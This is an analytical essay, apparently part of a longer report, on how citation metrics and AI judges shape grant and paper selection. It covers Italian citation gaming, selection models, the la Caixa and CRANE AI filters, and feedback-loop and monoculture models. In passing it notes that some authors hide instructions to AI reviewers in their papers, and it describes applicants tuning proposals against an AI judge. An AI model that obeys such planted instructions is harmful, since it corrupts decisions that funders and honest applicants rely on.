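Researchers can also trade citations with friends, which a count of self-citations misses. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) tried to capture both practices with a national measure called inwardness, the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with an author in that country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 307 come from papers with an Italian author, inwardness is 30.7%. Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points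 between 2000 and 2008, close to the average of 1.2 for a group of eleven wealthy countries. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 4.0 for the group.

Baccini and colleagues rule out a surge in international collaboration, which would also raise inwardness. They consider it implausible that Italian researchers in most fields suddenly narrowed their interests, though they have no direct evidence against this. Italy had the largest increase of the group in 23 of 27 fields. Their explanation fits least well in two of these, the arts and humanities and the social sciences, where accreditation mostly did not depend on citations. They advise caution about both because the database covers them poorly. Their study shows that something unusual happened in Italy, but a national total is weak evidence about individual motives.

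The defence of Italian researchers also has a weakness. *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes the charge using data on the world's most-cited scientists, who would pass the thresholds easily and so would have the least reason to respond to them.

Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the count. This would remove the direct reward, but self-citation also draws other researchers' attention to a paper. Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate from Norway that each self-citation leads to about three citations from other people within five years. The estimate may be too high, since productive researchers both cite themselves more and attract more attention. If it is even partly right, the corrected count would still reward self-citation indirectly. The count would also still include citations that researchers trade with each other.

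### How weak methods could spread without cheating

Italian professors could respond to the thresholds because they knew the rules. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that a metric can damage research even if nobody responds to it. Natural selection needs variation, consequences for survival, and inheritance, and research methods have all three. Laboratories use different methods, researchers whose methods produce more papers get more jobs, and students learn their methods from the people who got the jobs.

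Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of this process. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, later rebuilt it from the written description. The model repeats four steps:

1. Each laboratory either tests a new hypothesis or repeats an earlier study. Laboratories that put more effort into each study complete fewer of them.
2. The study gives a positive or negative result, which may be wrong.
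3. The laboratory tries to publish the result and earns credit if it succeeds. New positive findings earn more than replications.
4. An old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a lot of credit, with small random changes.

The harm comes from how effort affects errors. If *W* is a laboratory's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and *e* is its effort, then its chance of "detecting" an effect that doesn't exist is

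*α* = *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

With power *W* = 0.8 and effort *e* = 75, the false-positive rate *α* is 5%, the conventional standard in many fields. With *e* = 1 it is 67%. Suppose a careful laboratory (*e* = 75) and a careless one (*e* = 1) each test 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true. Both get 8 true positives, but the careful one gets about 4.5 false positives and the careless one gets 60. The careless laboratory therefore has more than five times as many positive findings to publish, and 88% of them are wrong. It also finishes sooner. If hiring committees count papers, they will favor the careless laboratory's students.

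In the simulations, effort collapsed and the false-positive rate rose to about 67%. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. When Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model, they found that a coding error in the original had hidden a period when laboratories did almost nothing but sloppy replications. As effort fell, these had become the easiest way to earn credit. The laboratories stopped when sloppy new research began to earn more credit. A funder that rewards replications by counting them may therefore get careless ones.

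The result depends on the assumptions that careful work reduces output, that positive findings are easier to publish, and that the people who hire can't distinguish careful papers from careless ones. The first two are realistic in many fields. The third is too strong as a general description, since colleagues read each other's work and reputations for sloppiness spread. Laboratories in the model also can't choose better hypotheses. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) adds that option and finds that careful work can become advantageous again if theory helps laboratories identify hypotheses that are more likely to be true.

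Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no upward trend despite decades of advice to use larger samples. They also cite a French study of evolutionary biologists, in which those hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications and those hired in 2013 had 22. Both findings fit their model. But consistently low power doesn't show that methods got worse, and researchers may run small studies because large ones are expensive. The model shows that honest people can produce this outcome, but it doesn't show how much of today's unreliable research came about this way.

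### What a narrow win is worth

Selection matters more if one decision influences the next. The best causal evidence on this comes from the Netherlands. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied grants for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates, comparing applicants who scored just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so a large difference in what happened to them later is probably due to the grant.

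Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that achievements from the first grant explained the winners' later success, so winning itself seems to have been an advantage. The gap also arose partly because the losers applied less often afterwards.

The scores in this study came from human reviewers, not a metric, and the result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. The study also measured money, so it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done better science. But it shows how a trivial difference in scores can become a large difference in careers. If an AI judge's preference for confident wording moved one applicant from 41st to 40th in our funder's competition, and careers there worked as they do in the Netherlands, that applicant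 would gain much more than one grant. Anyone who later compared that applicant's career with the career of the person who fell to 41st would probably conclude that the judge had chosen well.

### Attempts to remove a metric

In 1999 Australia's government proposed to drop publication counts from its funding formula because they had probably increased volume at the expense of quality. By then many universities depended on them. Publications were supposed to determine 10% of the main research allocation, but over half of the universities received more than 10% of their allocation this way, and one received over 40%. The committee representing all 36 universities called publications "the only measure able to fulfil all the requirements", and the government gave way. Butler recounts that it then nearly trebled the money distributed by formula. Publication counts stayed in Australia's research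 block grants until 2017.

This is the clearest real example of part of what the fifth premise predicts. The proxy's faults were easy to recognise, but it survived because many institutions had come to rely on the income and no one could offer a replacement they trusted. The costs did not end it either, although Central Queensland University reported spending more on collecting and checking its publication records than the publications earned.

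An international reform movement emerged over the same period. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks funders and universities not to use a journal's citation rate to judge an individual paper or researcher. The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using metrics, including that metrics should support expert judgement and that evaluators should use several indicators. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) followed in 2022, and its members promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgement. According to Thelwall, all three hold that peer review is better than citation indicators, which can only play a supporting role.

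Counting the organisations that have signed these documents is much easier than showing that their decisions changed. A university can remove the impact factor from its promotion rules while its professors still consider where candidates have published. A convincing test would compare who got hired before and after a university signed, and make the same comparison at similar universities that did not sign.

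Baccini and colleagues consider Italy a warning to the reformers. Italy used several indicators, as the Leiden Manifesto advises, and left the final decision to expert committees, but researchers still adapted to the numbers. This is a fair objection to relying on a mixture of indicators. It is less fair to the manifesto as a whole, because Italy's committees normally could not accredit anyone who failed the thresholds. Our funder would create a similar barrier if it let an AI judge reject 300 proposals before anyone read them.

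Seeber and colleagues report that some disciplinary committees in Italy agreed to consider other criteria and to monitor self-citations. So committees can reduce a metric's influence without abolishing it, at least when they can see how people are exploiting it.

### How AI scores differ from counts

Italian professors seem to have changed their citation habits within months of learning the criteria, even though each new citation requires a published paper. Applicants who test rewrites on an AI judge could adapt much faster. They also wouldn't need other researchers to cite their work, because the AI score depends only on text they control.

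AI scores are also more opaque. An Australian university could calculate to the dollar what one more article would earn it, but an applicant can't calculate how much a particular sentence will change a language model's score. Thelwall argues that even full knowledge of a model's workings would reveal little about why it gives a score, and that its written justifications seem too vague to help. Applicants can still manipulate the score without understanding it, by keeping the highest-scoring of 20 rewrites. Similarly, methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model without the laboratories needing to understand why. Opacity is a bigger obstacle for the funder, which has to work out what it has been rewarding.

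Researchers would also find it harder to detect that applicants had adapted to an AI judge. They could measure the Italian response because reference lists are public and show who cited whom. Private queries to an AI judge leave no public record, and a proposal that someone has rewritten 20 times may look like any other well-written proposal. To repeat Abramo and colleagues' study, a funder would have to keep every proposal and a working copy of every judge it had used, to score old and new proposals with the same model.

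On the other hand, a funder can replace an AI judge overnight, without waiting years for new citations to accumulate, and applicants who have tuned their proposals to the old judge may lose their advantage. But a supplier can also update the model without the funder's involvement, and this year's scores then can't be compared with last year's. Replacing a judge is also still a political decision, even when it is technically easy. Australia could have deleted one term from a formula in 1999, but the universities that benefited from that term objected. Institutions that do well under a particular AI judge would have the same reason to defend it.

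The strongest argument for AI scores over citation counts is that AI scores can take more into account. Thelwall points out that rewarding citations can push researchers away from applied work whose users never write papers. An AI judge can consider benefits to society as well as rigour and originality, though he thinks the evidence that current models do this is weak. However, AI scores could tempt authors to oversell their abstracts, and Thelwall expects that editors would have a reason to let them if journals competed on AI scores as they now compete on impact factors. Exaggerated abstracts would affect readers more than unnecessary references do, because most readers can ignore the references at the end of a paper, but the abstract is often the only part they read.

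## Where AI scores already enter funding and publication decisions

The influence of an AI judge depends on how people use its output. It has the least influence when it gives authors comments they can ignore, and somewhat more when it helps reviewers, for example by checking their drafts, or supplies an extra review for people to read alongside the human ones. It has much more when it filters submissions, because it can remove work before any expert has assessed it. It would have the most if it chose the winners. Funders and conferences have tried all of these uses except the last, and a British research network came close to that in 2026, when it used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals it received.

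### More submissions and slow decisions

Organisations are trying these tools mainly because they have too much to read. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people in response, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are students or junior researchers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite an estimate that the time researchers in the United States, Britain and China spend on peer review is worth over $2 billion a year.

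Funders also want to decide faster. UKRI aims to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031, Salmon reports. In July 2026 it named AI as one way to help its panels meet that target, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). AI may also be adding to the pressure on funders, since it makes proposals easier to write. But Salmon points out that money is tighter too, so more researchers are competing for some grants.

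### An AI review for every paper

AAAI ran the largest official trial of AI peer review at its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that met the submission rules received at least two human reviews and one review labelled as AI-written. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 produced all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours.

The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and committee chairs. Baumann and colleagues report that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About half of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI had found problems that human reviewers would have missed.

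Although the AI reviews were only meant to advise, about one in seven of the committee members and chairs said one had changed their assessment of a paper, while more than half said it had not. The survey can't show whether the changed assessments were more accurate, or how many decisions they affected.

People read the AI reviews next to human ones, which probably helped. In Verma's own study, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models recommended accepting nearly all the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, recommended accepting about two-thirds. AAAI's system was more elaborate than a single prompt, so it may have been stricter, but a conference that followed recommendations like these would accept far more papers than it had room for.

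In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The tool could affect a paper's score only if the reviewer decided to change it. ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review. Baumann and colleagues say that conferences rarely disclose such automation, so others may be doing the same.

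### Reviewers who use AI on their own

Most of the AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 came from individual reviewers, not an official system. By the detection program's count mentioned earlier, AI-written reviews made up about a fifth of the total, and at least 8,015 of the 19,490 papers had one or more. Each review included a rating that the people making the final decisions could see. ICLR is therefore probably a larger example of AI influence on selection than any funder's filter. However, a reviewer can choose a rating and then ask a model to write the explanation, so nobody knows how many of the ratings were chosen by a model.

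ICLR allowed reviewers to write with AI, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited it for the main reviewing tasks. In 2026, ICML, another large machine learning conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use AI to help understand the paper and polish the review, or could not use it at all. To enforce the stricter option, the organisers watermarked the PDFs so that a review would contain a trace if the reviewer had given the file to a language model.

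They flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a rule that the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which were apparently the offending reviewers' own work. The policy seems at least partly enforceable, since they caught hundreds of people, though Baumann and colleagues call it impossible to enforce. The watermark would miss a reviewer who typed a description of the paper into a chatbot, so the true violation rate was probably higher than 1%.

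Private use is also common outside machine learning. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. So a funder or journal that has never adopted an AI judge may already be basing decisions partly on AI opinions. It doesn't know which models its reviewers used or what they asked, and it can't test those models for bias.

Under the 2026 guidelines for one of its health programmes, the "la Caixa" Foundation lets reviewers use AI only to translate their comments or correct the grammar. But when they submit a report, the foundation's own AI tool checks it for errors and inconsistencies. The foundation can examine its own tool and apply it to everyone, which may be why it forbids reviewers to do something similar themselves. But any mistake in that tool affects every report, while reviewers who use AI privately may be using different models.

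### A filter with human checks

La Caixa also runs the best-documented AI filter for grant proposals, in its main health research programme. If all three models described earlier put a proposal in the bottom class, two experts read it. Either expert can send it on to normal peer review if they have a reasonable doubt.

| Year | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Restored by the experts | Removed |
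|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial, no effect on applicants) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2026 | 800 | Not given | Not given | 79 |

The 2026 total comes from CaixaResearch and includes one applicant who withdrew after the models flagged the proposal. The experts overruled the models on 26% of the flagged proposals in 2022 and 36% in 2023, so they did not simply follow the models. None of the proposals they restored won a grant, which suggests the models mostly predicted correctly what would succeed in this competition.

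The 2022 trial also produced one serious mistake, when both experts agreed to remove a flagged proposal that went on to win a grant through the normal process. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that its description was very different from those that usually succeed, and that its reviewers had disagreed about it because they thought its impact might be too local. Human readers were supposed to rescue unusual projects like this one. The experts had also complained that knowing a proposal had been flagged might make them less neutral. The foundation replied that wrongly removing a good proposal is much worse than sending a weak one to review.

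The filter saves a modest amount of work. Each proposal that reaches peer review needs at least three reviewers, so removing 79 proposals in 2026 avoided at least 237 reviews, about a tenth of the total. Two experts still had to look at every flagged proposal, though less thoroughly than a reviewer would.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommended monitoring whether the filter affects women more than men. In 2026, 11.1% of proposals led by women (39) failed to get past this step, compared with 8.6% of those led by men (38). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The same gap over several years would be less likely to be chance, but it still wouldn't show whether the models or the experts were responsible.

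Being filtered out at the AI-assisted step now also has more serious consequences for applicants. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 call, researchers whose proposals failed at this step could still take part in future calls. But under the foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), anyone who was a principal investigator on a proposal rejected at this step in 2026 cannot lead one in 2027. The same ban applies to researchers whose proposals scored below 5.5 out of 8 in peer review, but those proposals received a full review by at least three experts.

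The 2025 rules also allowed no appeal, but they link to a paper in which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that applicants need a way to contest a rejection. Several of those colleagues work for the foundation. If the filter wrongly removes an applicant, that person could now lose two years instead of one.

### CRANE's AI triage

CRANE is a network of cybersecurity researchers led by the University of Oxford. It has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, according to UKRI's *Cybersecurity network to make the UK safer and more resilient*. In June 2026 CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 to distribute and a limit of £50,000 per project.

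CRANE (2026) had warned applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for an online talk the same month, CRANE (2026) added that its use of AI would be "subject to institutional limitations". In the call, CRANE listed seven criteria for reviewers and panel members, including research quality and novelty, deliverability and value for money, but didn't say which criteria an AI tool would apply, or that the tool could end an application.

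Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (25 September 2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person read them. People ranked only the remaining proposals, so the panel could not save any that the AI had rejected. Most applicants would probably have understood the call to mean that a person would review their proposal, although CRANE could argue that it kept its promises because it used AI only for the initial assessment.

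After protests from academics, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (5 October 2026). The results of that second review would show how many of the rejected proposals human reviewers wanted to fund. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed and doesn't mention the AI triage or the new review.

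CRANE's filter rejected half of the proposals with no human check, while la Caixa's rejected about a tenth and people checked the rejections. Both differences made CRANE's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a filter's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers' scores, like those of the best model in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of proposals would lose about 4% of those that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth. Removing the lowest 30%, as our imaginary funder does, would lose about 15% of them, and removing half would lose nearly a third. CRANE's tool could have been better or worse than this, but a filter with a correlation this low can safely remove only a small share of proposals, not half.

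### UKRI's trial and the ERC's ban

UKRI had announced its own plans on 10 September, the day before CRANE was due to give applicants their results. From October 2026 it is introducing eight measures:

- limiting applications where it expects large numbers
- concentrating some funding on larger and longer awards
- letting programme directors choose how to assess proposals
- using interviews to check some applicants in person
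- having applicants review each other's proposals, known as distributed peer review
- testing early rejection by its own staff
- weighting several criteria according to the aims of each call
- exploring AI-assisted assessment

Only the last of these uses AI to judge proposals. The early rejections most resemble CRANE's triage, but UKRI staff will make them. The interviews may partly be a response to AI, since UKRI wants extra assurance about some higher-risk awards and language models can now write convincing proposals.

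UKRI will begin its work on AI assessment with a retrospective trial that compares an AI judge's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a cautious start because no applicant can lose a grant as a result. But the trial can only measure agreement with earlier panels, which also made mistakes. Nobody wrote the old proposals with an AI judge in mind, so the trial also can't show how applicants would respond to one. The judge could do well in the trial and then get worse once applicants knew about it.

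The European Research Council takes the opposite approach. Its March 2026 guidelines require reviewers to keep proposals confidential and not to delegate the evaluation. The second requirement prohibits evaluating proposals even with a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and sends no data elsewhere, which confidentiality alone would permit. Reviewers may not read an AI summary in place of the proposal, edit an AI-written first draft of a review, or use AI to check whether their review has missed an important point. They may use AI to search for background information and to translate or polish what they have written, as long as the proposal stays confidential.

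The ERC's ban on using AI to check for missed points is the hardest to justify if the AAAI respondents were right that AI notices problems people overlook. The ERC reasons that deciding what matters in a proposal is part of the reviewer's job. A reviewer who sees a model's list of weaknesses may also struggle to form an independent view. But the guidelines mostly depend on reviewers' honesty, because the ERC cannot detect a model running on a private computer.

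Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had prohibited generative AI in peer review, citing concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. Several funders, including national agencies in China, Canada, Norway and Russia, were nevertheless using automated systems to match proposals with reviewers. Matching can affect a proposal's chances by determining who reads it, but it doesn't produce a score.

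### Which parts of the feedback loop exist

On a modest scale, AI scores already affect who is selected, which is the first part of the loop. La Caixa uses a filter to help remove about a tenth of its proposals, and AI-written reviews contributed to thousands of decisions at ICLR. CRANE, a small organisation that gave away little money, adopted a much harsher filter than its parent funder has tested.

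The second part, in which applicants adapt to the AI, is possible but mostly unobserved. Authors have cheap rewriting tools, and some have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. But no one has shown that applicants to la Caixa, for example, write differently because of its filter. Adapting may soon become easier. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists the foundation's plans for a proposal-writing assistant and for public access to the filter's algorithm. Public access would let researchers check the filter for bias, but it would also let applicants revise a draft until it passed.

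The third part, in which selection shapes the data that later judges learn from, is beginning to appear. La Caixa's plan to retrain its models every year, partly on proposals the filter removed, would create this link. ICLR's reviews could create another unintentionally. Developers already use ICLR ratings to test AI judges, as Tong and colleagues did, and anyone who trained a judge on the 2026 reviews without removing the AI-written ones would be training it partly on other models' output. How much either would change how a judge scores work is still conjecture.

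It is too early to see much of the final part of proxy lock-in, in which researchers change what they study or what they consider good work. La Caixa's filter first affected applicants in 2023, and La Caixa funds projects for up to three years, so the first projects selected with the filter's help are only now producing final results.

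## How feedback could lock a proxy in

Nobody has yet observed how AI judges affect a field over decades, so the argument that they could cause lock-in rests on mathematical models, simulations and studies of individual steps in the feedback loop. Lock-in could happen in four ways. Judges may learn from outcomes that earlier funding decisions produced. Authors may converge on whatever scores well. Many institutions may use similar judges. A judge may also keep applying standards that researchers have since dropped.

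### Outcomes the judge helped to produce

A prediction that a project will be highly cited can win it a grant, which pays for the research that people later cite. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict.

Suppose half of our funder's 1,000 proposals are worded confidently and half cautiously, and the two halves are equal in merit. A funded project gets 20 citations on average. Without a grant, the researchers do a smaller version that gets 8. In the first year the judge scores confident wording slightly higher, so 30 of the 40 grants go to confident proposals. The confident half then averages 8.72 citations per project and the cautious half 8.24. A judge retrained on these data predicts more citations for confident proposals, which is correct, but only because they got more of the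 grants. If the funder now gives all 40 grants to confident proposals, the averages become 8.96 and 8.00, which doubles the gap.

At that point, retraining changes nothing, because the judge predicts that confident proposals will do better, the funder acts on the prediction, and they do better. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, and they prove that under certain conditions repeated retraining settles at a stable point with nearly the lowest possible prediction error. Low error is not reassuring here, because a judge that preferred cautious wording would have been just as accurate once the funder acted on its predictions. The judge's slight preference in the first year determined which kind of proposal came to do better.

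The effect depends on how many citations a grant itself adds. If it added none, there would be no loop. Some boost is likely, since grants pay for research, but it is smaller if rejected applicants find money elsewhere. A developer could estimate the boost by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, then subtract it from funded projects' citation counts before training. The Dutch study of early-career grants used the same comparison to measure the effect on later funding.

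Subtraction doesn't help with projects that never happen. Suppose the judge always ranks proposals on languages with few speakers below the cut-off. After ten years the funder has outcomes for 400 funded projects, none of them about such a language, and another 400 collected the same way would add no evidence about projects on these languages. The developers can leave the rejected proposals out of the training data, so the judge learns nothing about them, or label them as weak, so it learns from its own rejections. La Caixa plans to retrain its filter partly on proposals the filter removed, which risks reinforcing its mistakes unless the experts who curate the data catch them.

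Missing outcomes are a smaller problem for papers than for grants, because a paper that one conference rejects often appears elsewhere and collects citations. This let Rasool and colleagues test ReviewGuard on 2,365 rejected papers.

### Authors who converge

Applicants can see which proposals win and write more like them. In an experiment, Baumann and colleagues found that papers became more alike when a language model rewrote them to appeal to AI reviewers. Outside the laboratory, Zheng (2026) measured how heavily ICLR abstracts rely on long words that are not technical terms (*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*). The average rose by about a third between 2018 and 2025, mostly after 2023. This is probably because authors started writing with chatbots, not because they were writing for AI judges, but it shows that a whole field's style can change within two or three years.

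Funding data show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues summarise a study by Qian and colleagues in which grant proposals with more signs of AI writing were less distinct from other proposals. These proposals also did better at the US National Institutes of Health, but the study found no comparable advantage at the National Science Foundation.

Convergence in topics would matter more than convergence in wording. Hao, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact while narrowing what science as a whole studies. As You and colleagues describe the result, AI makes researchers more productive, but their output clusters around established work. This finding concerns AI as a research tool, not AI as a judge. The two could still interact, because a judge trained on the resulting literature would be trained mainly on topics that suit AI tools.

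Research topics can also narrow without AI judges. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers published since 1990. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This trend began before funders or conferences used AI judges, so anyone who attributes a narrower field after 2026 to AI judges will have to separate their effect from it.

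### One judge for many funders

A researcher whose proposal is rejected by one funder can usually try another, but this helps less if both funders use the same judge. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that employers can make worse hiring decisions overall when they share one algorithm than when each uses its own method, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate.

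Suppose researchers send an excellent but unusual proposal to three funders. If each funder's panel has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, and the panels err independently, all three reject it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the funders instead use the same AI judge, which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the proposal and gives it the same score each time, all three reject it 20% of the time. Each funder has become more accurate, but the proposal is about seven times as likely to get no money. Real panels share some prejudices, so their errors are not fully independent and the true difference would be smaller.

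*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this kind of result outcome homogenization. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. In its model of a hiring market, monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though the paper leaves open whether this holds in other models.

The reassuring result may well apply to grants. If there are many good proposals for every grant, a funder that always misses one kind can still fund 40 good projects. Lock-in depends less on this year's average than on whether anyone funds the neglected kind and sees how it does. Funders that use different judges can learn from each other's grants about the kinds of project they miss, but funders that share a judge are all missing the same outcomes and can't discover the mistake from each other's results. AI reviewers already agree with each other much more than human reviewers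 do, so buying judges from two suppliers may not restore much variety.

### A judge fixed to old ratings

Zheng also found that human reviewers' standards changed while an AI reviewer's stayed the same. Changes in human standards are hard to detect because the papers change too, so Zheng used an AI reviewer as a fixed point of comparison. One family of models had reviewed ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025 with a single prompt, all between February and April 2025, producing 81,850 reviews. If the AI reviewer's preference for long non-technical words stays constant across the eight years of papers while the human preference falls, the humans have probably changed.

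At the start of the period, a one standard deviation increase in an abstract's use of such words was associated with human scores 0.142 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for length and other features of the text. By the end, the association was −0.015, close to zero. For the AI reviewer, it was 0.080 at the start and 0.082 at the end. Comparing only the start and end somewhat exaggerates the change. Using all eight years, Zheng estimates that the human preference fell by 0.01 a year relative to the AI preference, or about 0.07 in total.

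Zheng argues that reviewers stopped treating elaborate prose as a good sign because it used to take effort and can now be produced with a prompt. An AI judge tuned to ratings from before 2023 would keep rewarding it. This prediction is an inference, since the study's AI reviewer was not trained on old ICLR ratings. The method also assumes that a change in the mix of papers would push both preferences in the same direction. It measured only abstracts, while the AI reviewer read full papers, often in versions that the authors had since revised.

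This finding is encouraging because reviewers seem to have given a proxy less weight as it lost its value. A funder that replaced them with a fixed AI judge would lose that correction.

The study in which 63 researchers rated the same idea twice is weaker evidence of changing standards than its title suggests. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.12). Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in the weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other criteria. If reviewers just rate everything more generously, a funder's ranking stays the same. A few weeks is also too short to show whether a field's standards have changed.

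### How checking ties scores to merit

Independent checks would weaken all four routes, because they bring in information that earlier scores didn't shape. The formula from You and colleagues given earlier offers a way to calculate how much. To derive it, they start with a paper's merit *T*, the probability *q* that reviewers verify the paper, and the error Δ that reviewers make when they rely on proxies instead. They write the score as

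*S* = *T* + (1 − *q*)Δ.

Because they assume that Δ is unrelated to *T*, the covariance of score and merit is just Var(*T*), and the variance of the score is Var(*T*) + (1 − *q*)²Var(Δ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the earlier formula for the correlation between score and merit, which they call truth-coupling:

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*), where *r* = Var(Δ)/Var(*T*).

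This formula doesn't fit the process they describe. They say that reviewers verify a paper with probability *q* and otherwise score it by proxy. Under that rule, a paper's score contains either the whole error or none of it, but the equation for *S* gives every paper a diluted error. Let *B* be 1 for a paper that nobody verified and 0 for one that somebody did. The score is then *T* + *B*Δ. Since *B*² equals *B*, the variance of *B*Δ is (1 − *q*)Var(Δ), without the square, and

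ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)*r*).

For example, suppose a conference can thoroughly check 5,000 papers, and proxy errors have four times the variance of merit (*r* = 4). The conference can check half of its papers if it receives 10,000, but only an eighth if writing tools push submissions to 40,000.

| Papers received | Share verified | ρ with the square | ρ without the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
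| 40,000 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Under the corrected formula, more checking still brings scores closer to merit, but partial checking helps less than the published formula implies. To reach a correlation of 0.8 in this example, the conference would have to verify 86% of its papers instead of 62.5%. The published formula, with its squared term, would be right if reviewers checked the same fraction of every paper and the unchecked error shrank in proportion. Both formulas assume that a verified paper gets exactly the score it deserves. That is optimistic, because reviewers can find out by rerunning a paper's code whether its numbers are right, but not whether they matter.

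Authors in the model also decide how to spend their time. If *e* is the share of effort that goes into substance and the rest goes into polish, the author's expected score is

*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)*g*(1 − *e*),

where *f* is the return to substance, which grows more slowly as effort increases, and *g* is the return to polish when nobody verifies the paper. This is an average over papers, so the factor (1 − *q*) is correct here. Suppose the first hours spent on substance raise the score at a rate of 1, and *g* is 1.5. Authors then put all their effort into polish if reviewers verify a third of papers or fewer. If better writing tools double *g* to 3, this happens at two-thirds or fewer.

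You et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable if claims keep multiplying and the capacity to check them doesn't grow. That follows from their model's assumptions, but one of these is that authors care only about their scores. Real authors who also want to be right would keep doing some substantive work well past the point where authors in the model stop.

### When authors and reviewers reinforce each other

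You and colleagues treat checking as a matter of capacity, while Liu and colleagues let reviewers choose whether to do it. In their game, *x* is the share of authors whose work aims at acceptance instead of exploration, and *y* is the share of reviews that rely on quick signals instead of careful assessment. An author's gain from aiming at acceptance is

*D*_A = *α* + *βy*,

and a reviewer's gain from relying on quick signals is

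*D*_R = *γ* + *κx*.

The first term in each equation is the gain when everyone on the other side behaves well. For authors, *α* combines the effort they save with the difference in their chance of acceptance under careful review. For reviewers, *γ* is the time they save minus the value they place on being accurate. The second terms represent the feedback. *β* measures how much the gain from acceptance-oriented work rises as quick reviewing spreads, and *κ* measures how much the gain from quick reviewing rises as acceptance-oriented work adds to the reviewing load. Each practice spreads when its total gain is positive and declines when it is negative.

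If *α* and *γ* are negative but *α* + *β* and *γ* + *κ* are positive, the community has two stable outcomes. Either all authors explore and all reviewers are careful, or no authors explore and no reviewers are careful. Authors switch when *y* passes a tipping point at −*α*/*β*, and reviewers switch when *x* passes one at −*γ*/*κ*.

If *α* = −0.2, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = −0.3 and *κ* = 0.5, authors prefer acceptance-oriented work when more than 40% of reviews are quick, and reviewers prefer quick reviews when more than 60% of authors aim at acceptance. Both shares fall to zero if both start below their tipping points, and both rise to one if both start above. If only one starts above, the shares move in opposite directions and the outcome depends on which moves faster.

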